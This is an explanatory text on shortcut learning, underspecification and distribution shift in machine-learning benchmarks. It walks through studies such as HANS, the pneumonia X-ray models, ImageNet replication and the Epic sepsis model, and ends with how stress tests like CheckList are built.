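Holding out photographs at random does not help, just as it did not with the startup's blood samples, because the background also matches the animal in about 95% of the test images. With 10,000 test images, the background model's two-point lead would be about six standard errors, so choosing that model would look very safe even though it is the wrong choice.

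In about 50 of every 1,000 test images, the animal stands on the wrong background. The background model gets all of these wrong, while the shape model gets 46 or 47 right. Scoring these images separately would expose the shortcut, but someone would first have to suspect the background and sort the images by it.

If a cue matches the label in every image, accuracy on those images can't show whether a model relies on that cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could classify every picture correctly by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it could only guess when the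 shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to use location.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on its training data, and the model can learn any cue that reduces those errors. Geirhos and colleagues describe several reasons why the cue is often a shortcut. Ordinary data contain many shortcuts. For example, cows tend to stand on grass, so a model can use the grass to identify them, and collecting more photographs in the same way does not remove the pattern. Once a simple cue predicts the labels well, learning more would reduce the usual measure of error only slightly. The usual training methods also favour simple rules.

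A model's design affects which solutions are simple for it to learn. The network that learned location could do so because it had a separate connection to every pixel. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken that shortcut. But convolutional networks take a different shortcut by relying heavily on texture, and standard ones classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

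### Word overlap instead of grammar

One of the best-known early demonstrations comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using three shortcuts. They counted how often each gave the right or wrong answer in the training data of MNLI, a standard benchmark for the task.

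| Shortcut: assume a sentence implies | Example of a wrong inference | Right in MNLI | Wrong in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

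Each row's counts include those in the rows below it. Even the exceptions were weak evidence against the shortcuts. In 133 of the first row's 261 exceptions, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could handle those with another crude rule about words like "not".

McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. The team trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best. BERT got about 84% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, all four models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

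The test was harder than MNLI for people too. Three linguists averaged 97%. Online workers averaged 76%, but unlike the models, they did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data brought most of the models close to a perfect score on HANS. To check whether the models had only learned the sentence patterns in the test, McCoy and colleagues left some patterns out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing patterns well. But when the researchers left out passive sentences for which the right answer was yes, BERT scored 0% on them. The added data still contained many passive sentences for which the answer was no, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another.

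### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a network could do well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

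The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Much of the 0.931 must therefore have come from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. A rule that used only the name of the hospital got 0.861. On X-rays from a third group of hospitals, in Indiana, the network got 0.815.

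Another network, trained to recognise the hospital, correctly identified the source of over 99.9% of the X-rays from both institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The best evidence that the pneumonia networks used this information comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease. In each training set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out X-rays but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

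The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. The original network also did better on the Indiana X-rays than networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. It had learned something about pneumonia as well as a shortcut, and its score of 0.931 did not show how much each contributed.

Later models for detecting COVID-19 had a similar problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that these models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. But testing a model at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube doctors inserted to treat it. A model that detects tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

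### Underspecification

In the example with cows and camels, the background rule is selected because it is more accurate on the benchmark. In the example with stars and moons, location and shape were equally accurate, so the score gave no reason to choose either. D'Amour and colleagues call the second situation underspecification. One training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One of them may behave as desired, and choosing it would not lower benchmark accuracy, but the benchmark can't show which one it is.

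They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at once peaks at no more than 3% in the first case and at 58% in the second.

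A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so the training data leave far more about the model undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart.

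All the copies share the weakness shown by the fall from 75.9% to 19.7%, but the spread between their scores comes from chance in training. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict how well it would handle pixelated images. The seed mattered much less for some other changes, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The researchers also tested 30 copies of a larger model that had first trained on many more images. It did much better with every change, but its copies still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

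McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All began from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Their MNLI scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93% of the questions on average. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

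Depending on luck, a researcher who had trained only one of these copies might have concluded that BERT ignores word order or that it partly understands word order. One copy's stress-test result is therefore weak evidence about the training method. It is also weak evidence about a product's next version, even if the developer retrains the model the same way and its benchmark score does not change.

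### A fake-news benchmark in 2026

Models that rely on shortcuts can still get high scores. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of news articles used to train fake-news detectors. It contains 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Models routinely achieve F1 scores above 0.98 on it. F1 combines precision (the share of articles the model labels fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the model labels fake).

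Some of the shortcuts were obvious. The genuine and fake articles had different subject labels, so a classifier that saw only the label got a perfect score. The Reuters name appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones. In a random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Fixing all three problems lowered a simple word-based model's F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. When Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words, the model still scored 0.926. The two groups of publishers write differently in many small ways. For example, Reuters tends to name the weekday and attribute statements to a speaker, while the other sites mention videos and image credits.

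Verma then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on articles with some subject labels and tested it on articles with others. Its F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles with the training labels, but 0.2592 on the new subjects, where it flagged nearly all the fake articles but also about 77% of the genuine ones. When Verma trained it on older articles and tested it on newer ones, its F1 was 0.9922. The shortcut still worked because the publishers' habits had barely changed over the period, so it went undetected by a split by date, which researchers often recommend as a more realistic test.

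The F1 score of 0.2592 exaggerates how much the model had lost. Only 11.9% of the articles on new subjects were fake, compared with 46% in the ordinary test, and F1 tends to be lower when fakes are rarer. On a sample with the original share of fakes, F1 was 0.69. The threshold for calling an article fake was also badly placed, and the best possible threshold would have raised the score from 0.2592 to 0.80. But part of the loss was real. When Verma repeated the test with five random seeds, DistilBERT was worse every time than the best word-based model at ranking fake articles above genuine ones on new subjects, although it had been better on the ordinary test.

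All the genuine articles in training were about politics, so the model had probably learned to associate that topic with real news. Verma attributes the failure mainly to the publishers' styles, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the genuine articles on new subjects also came from Reuters.

A simpler cue, article length, had a similar effect in Urdu. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a model on a collection in which fake articles averaged 117 words and genuine ones 35. The model got an F1 of 0.93 on held-out articles from that collection. In a second collection, half the articles were fake and both kinds averaged about 165 words. The model labeled 99.7% of all the articles in this collection fake, as it would if it were simply labeling longer articles fake.

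### Robots that need not read their instructions

LIBERO is a robotics benchmark in which a simulated robot arm has to follow written instructions. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the benchmark with a small model that could not read. Because LIBERO uses a fixed set of instructions, they gave the model the number of each task instead.

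The small model came within one percentage point of the best published score on three of LIBERO's four parts, and within 6.4 points on the fourth. It beat OpenVLA on all four, though OpenVLA is almost 80 times as large and does read the instructions. Jiang and colleagues tried several versions on the test and reported the best, which probably raised the scores a little, but hardly enough to explain these results. The same kind of model was far behind the leaders on two other benchmarks, where good scores are harder to get without the skills it lacks. It scored 19% on RoboCasa, compared with 79% for the leader, and about 60% on RoboTwin 2.0, compared with 96%.

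Jiang and colleagues found a different weakness in CALVIN, a benchmark where a robot has to complete chains of five tasks. In training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When the researchers varied the starting positions within the training range, one leading model's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. Drawing new sequences of tasks changed the averages by no more than 0.11. They conclude that models have adapted too closely to the fixed positions, although those positions may also be easier than most.

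On a third benchmark, SimplerEnv, models could score well because of the choice of training data rather than general skill. A leading model with broad training had scored 95.8%. The researchers trained a much smaller model for each task on demonstrations recorded in simulation under conditions close to the test, and together these models scored 94.8%.

Jiang and colleagues compare the situation to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. Passing is then poor evidence of driving ability, but many who pass may still be good drivers. Likewise, Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the leading models lack skill.

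### Can behaviour show what a model has learned?

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues recommend adapting a rule from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with an advanced ability when a shortcut would explain its results. This is a sensible starting point, but the fact that a shortcut could explain the results does not prove that the model used it.

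The rats' behaviour revealed their shortcut, and so did the models' behaviour on HANS. This suggests that behaviour is enough to detect a shortcut, provided that someone runs the right tests. A shortcut is a rule that fails when certain conditions change, so a model that stayed accurate under every relevant change would not be relying on one. But nobody can try every change. Any finite set of tests is compatible with more than one rule, and testers can vary only the cues they think of. BERT did well on HANS after extra training, and its new mistakes appeared only because the researchers had left some sentence patterns out of that training.

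Verma makes a related argument about data. No publisher in the fake-news collection has both true and false articles, so we can't tell from a model's score whether it judges truth or recognises publishers. A new collection with both kinds of article from each publisher could distinguish the two.

Some researchers hope to learn more by looking inside the models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues on the 100 copies of BERT. Two copies belong to the same basin if someone can gradually change the internal numbers of one into those of the other while the error stays low. The copies that did relatively well on HANS were in one basin, and those that relied on word overlap were in another. The internal numbers therefore differed in a way that the MNLI scores did not show. But someone who saw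 only the two basins would still need a test such as HANS to find out which copies used grammar.

Evidence from inside a model is also easy to overinterpret, because a model can contain information without using it for the task. Other research had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, yet the first copy that McCoy and colleagues tested got 0% on swapped sentences. In the X-ray study, the images that highlighted the metal token came from the network trained to recognise hospitals, so they showed that the clue was available. The experiment with different pneumonia rates was better evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from.

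*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, based on olympiad mathematics, that tests whether evidence from inside a model can predict its failures. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed on most of the altered versions. In the organisers' early trials with one model, a classifier that used the model's internal representations was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time. These results varied by about 8 and 10 points respectively between rounds of testing, and guessing would give 50%, so the first classifier was barely better than chance.

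The organisers establish the right predictions by giving the model the altered problems and checking its answers, so they still judge the internal evidence by the model's behaviour. A method that learned to predict those results well could be used to detect a failure before anyone had written the test that exposes it.

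## What happens to scores when the data change

A model's score can fall on new data even if its accuracy on each kind of item stays the same. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the items in group A and 60% of those in group B. On a benchmark where 90% of the items come from group A, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5%. If only half the items it is used on come from group A, its accuracy falls to 77.5%.

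Usually accuracy within the groups changes too. Suppose that in use the model gets 93% on A and 50% on B, so its overall accuracy is 71.5%, which is 20 points below the benchmark score. Let w be a group's share of the benchmark and a the model's accuracy on that group, and let w′ and a′ be the same quantities in use. The drop then splits into two sums over the groups:

Σwa − Σw′a′ = Σ(w − w′)a + Σw′(a − a′)

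The sum with (w − w′) is the effect of the new mix, 14 points here, and the sum with (a − a′) is the effect of accuracy changes within the groups, 6 points. The split depends somewhat on the order of calculation. If we change the accuracies first and then the mix, the mix accounts for 17.2 points and the accuracy changes for 2.8.

A developer who has separate benchmark results for each group and knows the mix of groups in use can predict the 14 points. To find the other 6, the developer needs new data with correct answers. The split also depends on how the groups are defined, because what looks like a change within group B may be a change in the mix of two smaller groups inside it.

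Changing the mix of groups can also reverse a ranking. A second model that gets 90% on A and 80% on B would score 89% on the benchmark, behind the first model's 91.5%. With equal groups, it would score 85%, ahead of the first model's 77.5%. The second model scores higher whenever A's share is below 80%.

### Rebuilding two famous tests

In most real datasets nobody knows which groups matter, so researchers measure the total drop in score by collecting a new test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in 10. They tried to repeat every step that had produced the original tests. For ImageNet, they built a 10,000-image test by searching Flickr for pictures from a similar period and showing them to online workers in grids of 48, with instructions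 modelled on the original ones. For CIFAR-10, they built a 2,000-image test from the same large image collection as the original, and two of the researchers did the labelling that paid students had once done.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the rankings barely moved, and a straight line predicted the new ImageNet scores well:

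new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70% on the old test should therefore score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score about 68.6%.

To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let S and S′ be the old and new tests, D and D′ the sources they represent, and A a model's accuracy on each:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

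The difference A(D′) − A(S′) comes from chance in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, it is unlikely to exceed 1 point, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop. The difference A(S) − A(D) comes from years of tuning models on the same test, and A(D) − A(D′) comes from differences between the two sources of images.

A single model's score can't show whether tuning or a change of source lowered it, but comparing many models gives a clue. If tuning were the main cause, later models, which had more of it, should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was 1.69 points. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the lower scores to a small shift in the images, although they concede that tuning could have lowered every model's new score by about the same amount.

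They also showed that even a small shift in the data can change scores. A picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that it belongs to its category, roughly measures how easy it is to classify. The team built three ImageNet tests by applying different selection rules to the same pool of Flickr pictures, and removed incorrect labels by hand.

| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
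|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Selected most often in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule thus moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured frequencies were noisy, and some of the many poor pictures in the Flickr pool got high frequencies by luck. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality check, so their high frequencies were more likely to be accurate. Matching on measured frequencies therefore let harder pictures into the new test, which is the same error as trusting the best score from many tries.

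When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Most of the drop therefore probably occurred because the new test had more hard pictures. Those pictures are not necessarily hard for people. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images.

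### Accuracy on the line

The straight line turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks. They tested each model on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data and plotted it as a point, with its two accuracies as coordinates. Before fitting a line, they converted each accuracy with the function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

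Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = u × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + v

Here u and v are the slope and height of the line. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. On satellite images, it explained 98.4%. Those models had trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and were tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018, using only results from the lowest-scoring region of the world. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line but not off it.

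Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how such a line could arise. Give each model a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(s − τ). If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

A second test has its own μ and σ but the same s for each model, so the converted accuracies on the two tests must lie on a line. Suppose the second test is harder but has the same spread of difficulty, so that u is 1 and v is −0.4. A model with 95% on the first test gets 89.3% on the second, while a model with 80% gets 67.1%. The better model loses fewer points because it started near the top of the scale. Harder images alone can therefore produce a slope above 1 in plain percentages, which could mask a little overfitting. The slopes of 1.11 and 1.69 are thus good evidence against severe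 overfitting but weaker evidence against mild overfitting.

The account assumes that a model's skill, a single number, determines its score on both tests. That assumption fails if models can reach the same score by different rules. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the result expected from guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

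### Effective robustness

If better models usually do better on shifted data as well, a high score there may say little about robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second still has the higher score on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define a model's effective robustness as its distance above the line:

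ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on the standard and shifted tests, and β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. A model that scores 80% on the old ImageNet test should score 68.6% on the new one, according to the line above. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had been designed or trained to be robust. On unaltered photographs, most of them were close to the line. The main exceptions had trained on far more data, and even their advantage was small. A model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line on the rebuilt test, while another trained on 300 million images had no advantage, at 0.23 points below the line.

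A model can also be above the line and still be a bad choice. Some models trained on images with tiny, deliberately misleading changes averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But this training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and those based on ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower on the video test than the same network without it. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the difference in shifted accuracy, acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model f after the special training. A useful method should improve both this difference and the model's position relative to the line.

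Effective robustness also depends on which models define the line. The ordinary models here all learned from the same ImageNet training set. For a model trained on much of the internet, it is less clear which test more closely resembles its training data, so its distance from a line based on ImageNet models may partly reflect different training data.

### The case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases his defence of benchmarks on results like these. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its rankings rather than its scores. Researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had advised them to lock the sets away. In theory, this should have made the results worthless, yet the models that did best on ImageNet were also better elsewhere.

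A rebuilt ImageNet is a mild test of that claim, because the new pictures come from the same source and cover the same categories. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could. They chose 1,000 categories that do not occur in ImageNet and collected 1,000 pictures from the web for each. A program picked the pictures by their captions, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on this data, starting with AlexNet from 2012. They set the same limit on tuning for every design, so that they could not keep adjusting settings until the expected order appeared.

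The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were lower, ranging from about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but each design's relative improvement over AlexNet was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of improvements. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, they would probably have judged the same inventions to be advances.

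This is strong evidence about designs that researchers retrain for each new dataset, but not about a finished model that someone moves to new data, as a hospital does when it buys one. The nine designs also span about a decade of progress, so most of the gaps between them are large. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones had overlapping error bars.

Hardt himself thinks that the stability of rankings is at risk with language models, partly because some models have had more practice for the tests than others. He also points out that benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can then change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard uses average rank over five tasks. Model X beats model Y on three tasks and loses on two, so X leads with an average rank of 1.4 to Y's 1.6. Then model Z is added. It does worse than Y on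 every task but beats X on the two tasks that X lost to Y. X's average becomes 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6, so Y takes the lead although neither model has changed.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning." This is consistent with his defence of rankings, which concerns how benchmarks helped researchers find better methods. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, bases the distinction on how scores are used. A developer choosing between two versions only needs to know which is better, and a wrong choice mostly wastes some of the developer's time. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs the level of the score to be right, because a mistake would affect other people.

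### When better scores predict worse results

Rankings can also change, and may do so more often than the common finding of a straight line suggests. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that many tests of distribution shift leave out the change that matters most. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the model that used the background led on the benchmark and fell behind only when the backgrounds changed. If a shifted test still shows most cows on grass, that model stays ahead and the results fall on a line. The line then appears because the shortcut still works, so it is not evidence that models have avoided it.

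Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports this problem in many datasets from two popular collections, DomainBed and WILDS. It recommends giving priority to tests in which models' scores on the original and changed data do not fall along a line when the aim is to measure resistance to shortcuts. These tests suit that purpose, but they would be a poor way to predict performance in general, since some real changes are as mild as a new batch of photographs.

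A line for the whole test can also hide a different pattern in part of the test. Suppose one model is 10 points better than another on familiar data. On 45% of the shifted images it is 20 points better, and on the other 55% it is 5 points worse. It is still about 6 points ahead on the shifted images overall. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of standard tests for such images. It reports that the images on which higher familiar accuracy predicted lower shifted accuracy sometimes made up more than half of the test. A search like this will find some images by luck, but the images it found also had recognisable content in common, which luck would not produce.

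In other cases the reversal shows up across a whole test. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added versions pushed to rely on different features.

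Researchers could easily have missed this reversal in earlier studies. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared. The remaining models had similar accuracy on familiar data but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. The team found some degree of reversal in four of five further datasets. Many researchers choose the version with the best score on familiar data before testing it on shifted data, and in these cases this discards the most robust versions untested.

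Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce a negative correlation, where models that score higher on familiar data tend to score lower on changed data. A model that fits the wrong labels has to use irrelevant details, which may reduce its accuracy only slightly on familiar data but much more when the data change.

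### The Epic sepsis model

Transfer has been a problem for a model already widely used in hospitals. Epic, a company whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for the pneumonia networks, of 0.76 to 0.83.

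In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model using records from 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in about 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's chosen alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

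Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the model. Tuning could have helped with the alerts. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. But moving the threshold cannot change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. A different rate of sepsis alone also could not explain the lower AUC if patients with sepsis and those without it each looked the same as before.

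The timing of the predictions seems to matter more. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. Much of the gap may therefore come from different definitions of a successful prediction, and less from differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data. But an alert three hours after onset is much less useful to a doctor than one before it.

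Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, studied this further in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The original model's AUC was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance when they used only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The model had apparently been detecting signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they ordered.

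Epic revised the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Local training can reduce the mismatch between hospitals but does not ensure that warnings come early enough, so each hospital still has to test its version on new patients, using only the scores from before treatment starts.

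## How a stress test is built

A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients learns how the model performs in one new setting, but it needs their records first. In a stress test, developers create the new conditions themselves, so they can look for failures earlier and know exactly what changed.

Many stress tests for language models follow CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. One of their examples is a model that classifies tweets about airlines as positive, negative or neutral. Stress testing such a model takes six steps.

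1. State the skill and what should not matter to it. The model should judge the writer's attitude, and the place the writer is flying to should make no difference.
2. Choose a change. Here the tester replaces one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada".
3. Check that the task is still valid. The new tweet has to make sense and have the same right answer.
4. Run the model on both versions of each tweet, keeping everything else the same.
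5. Measure how often the answer changes and in which direction.
6. Look for other explanations of any difference, such as chance, or changed tweets that people also find harder.

When Ribeiro and colleagues ran this test in late 2019, Google's commercial model failed it in 20.8% of cases and Microsoft's in 7.0%. Nobody had to label the tweets, because the test only compares two answers from the same model.

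CheckList also includes simple items that testers write from scratch to check a single ability. Commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon all failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A research model, RoBERTa, failed on only 7.2%, so the technology of the time could handle most of these sentences.

### Kinds of change

| Change | Example | What a robust model does |
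|---|---|---|
| Edit that keeps the answer | A tweet mentions Canada instead of Cuba | Gives the same answer |
| Edit that changes the answer in a known way | "Once she was picked" becomes "before she was picked" | Reverses the order of events |
| Corrupted input | Artificial fog covers a photograph of a bird | Still names the bird |
| New population or date | A model trained on busy city streets meets a long, straight road | Predicts traffic about as well |
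| Added distraction | A program gains an unused function named after a word in the bug report | Ignores the function |
| Search for the worst case | A program tries tiny changes to a photograph until the classifier makes a mistake | Gives the right answer every time |

Edits that keep the right answer the same are not enough, because a model that called every tweet positive would pass all such tests. Contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, catch this kind of failure. Experts make small edits to a test item that change the right answer. If a model relies on a word or topic that appears in both versions, it tends to give both the same answer and so gets one wrong.

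Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent on a set only if it gets the original item and every edited version right. In one of their ten datasets, the model has to decide whether a sentence is true of two pictures. A leading model's accuracy was 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, and it was consistent on 30.1% of the sets. Larger sets are harder to get entirely right, so consistency scores are not comparable between datasets with sets of different sizes.

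Many later image tests were modeled on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They wrote programs that add 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so a tester can see how quickly a classifier gets worse as the corruption increases.

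Hendrycks and Dietterich measured average performance over common image corruptions, such as fog. A worst-case test is much harder to pass, because the model must handle every version of an item. If a model has an independent 90% chance of handling each of five versions, its average accuracy is 90%, but it handles all five only 59% of the time. The average is more useful for fog, which doesn't target a model's weaknesses, while the worst case matters more for a spam filter, because spammers keep trying until something gets through.

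### Is it still the same task?

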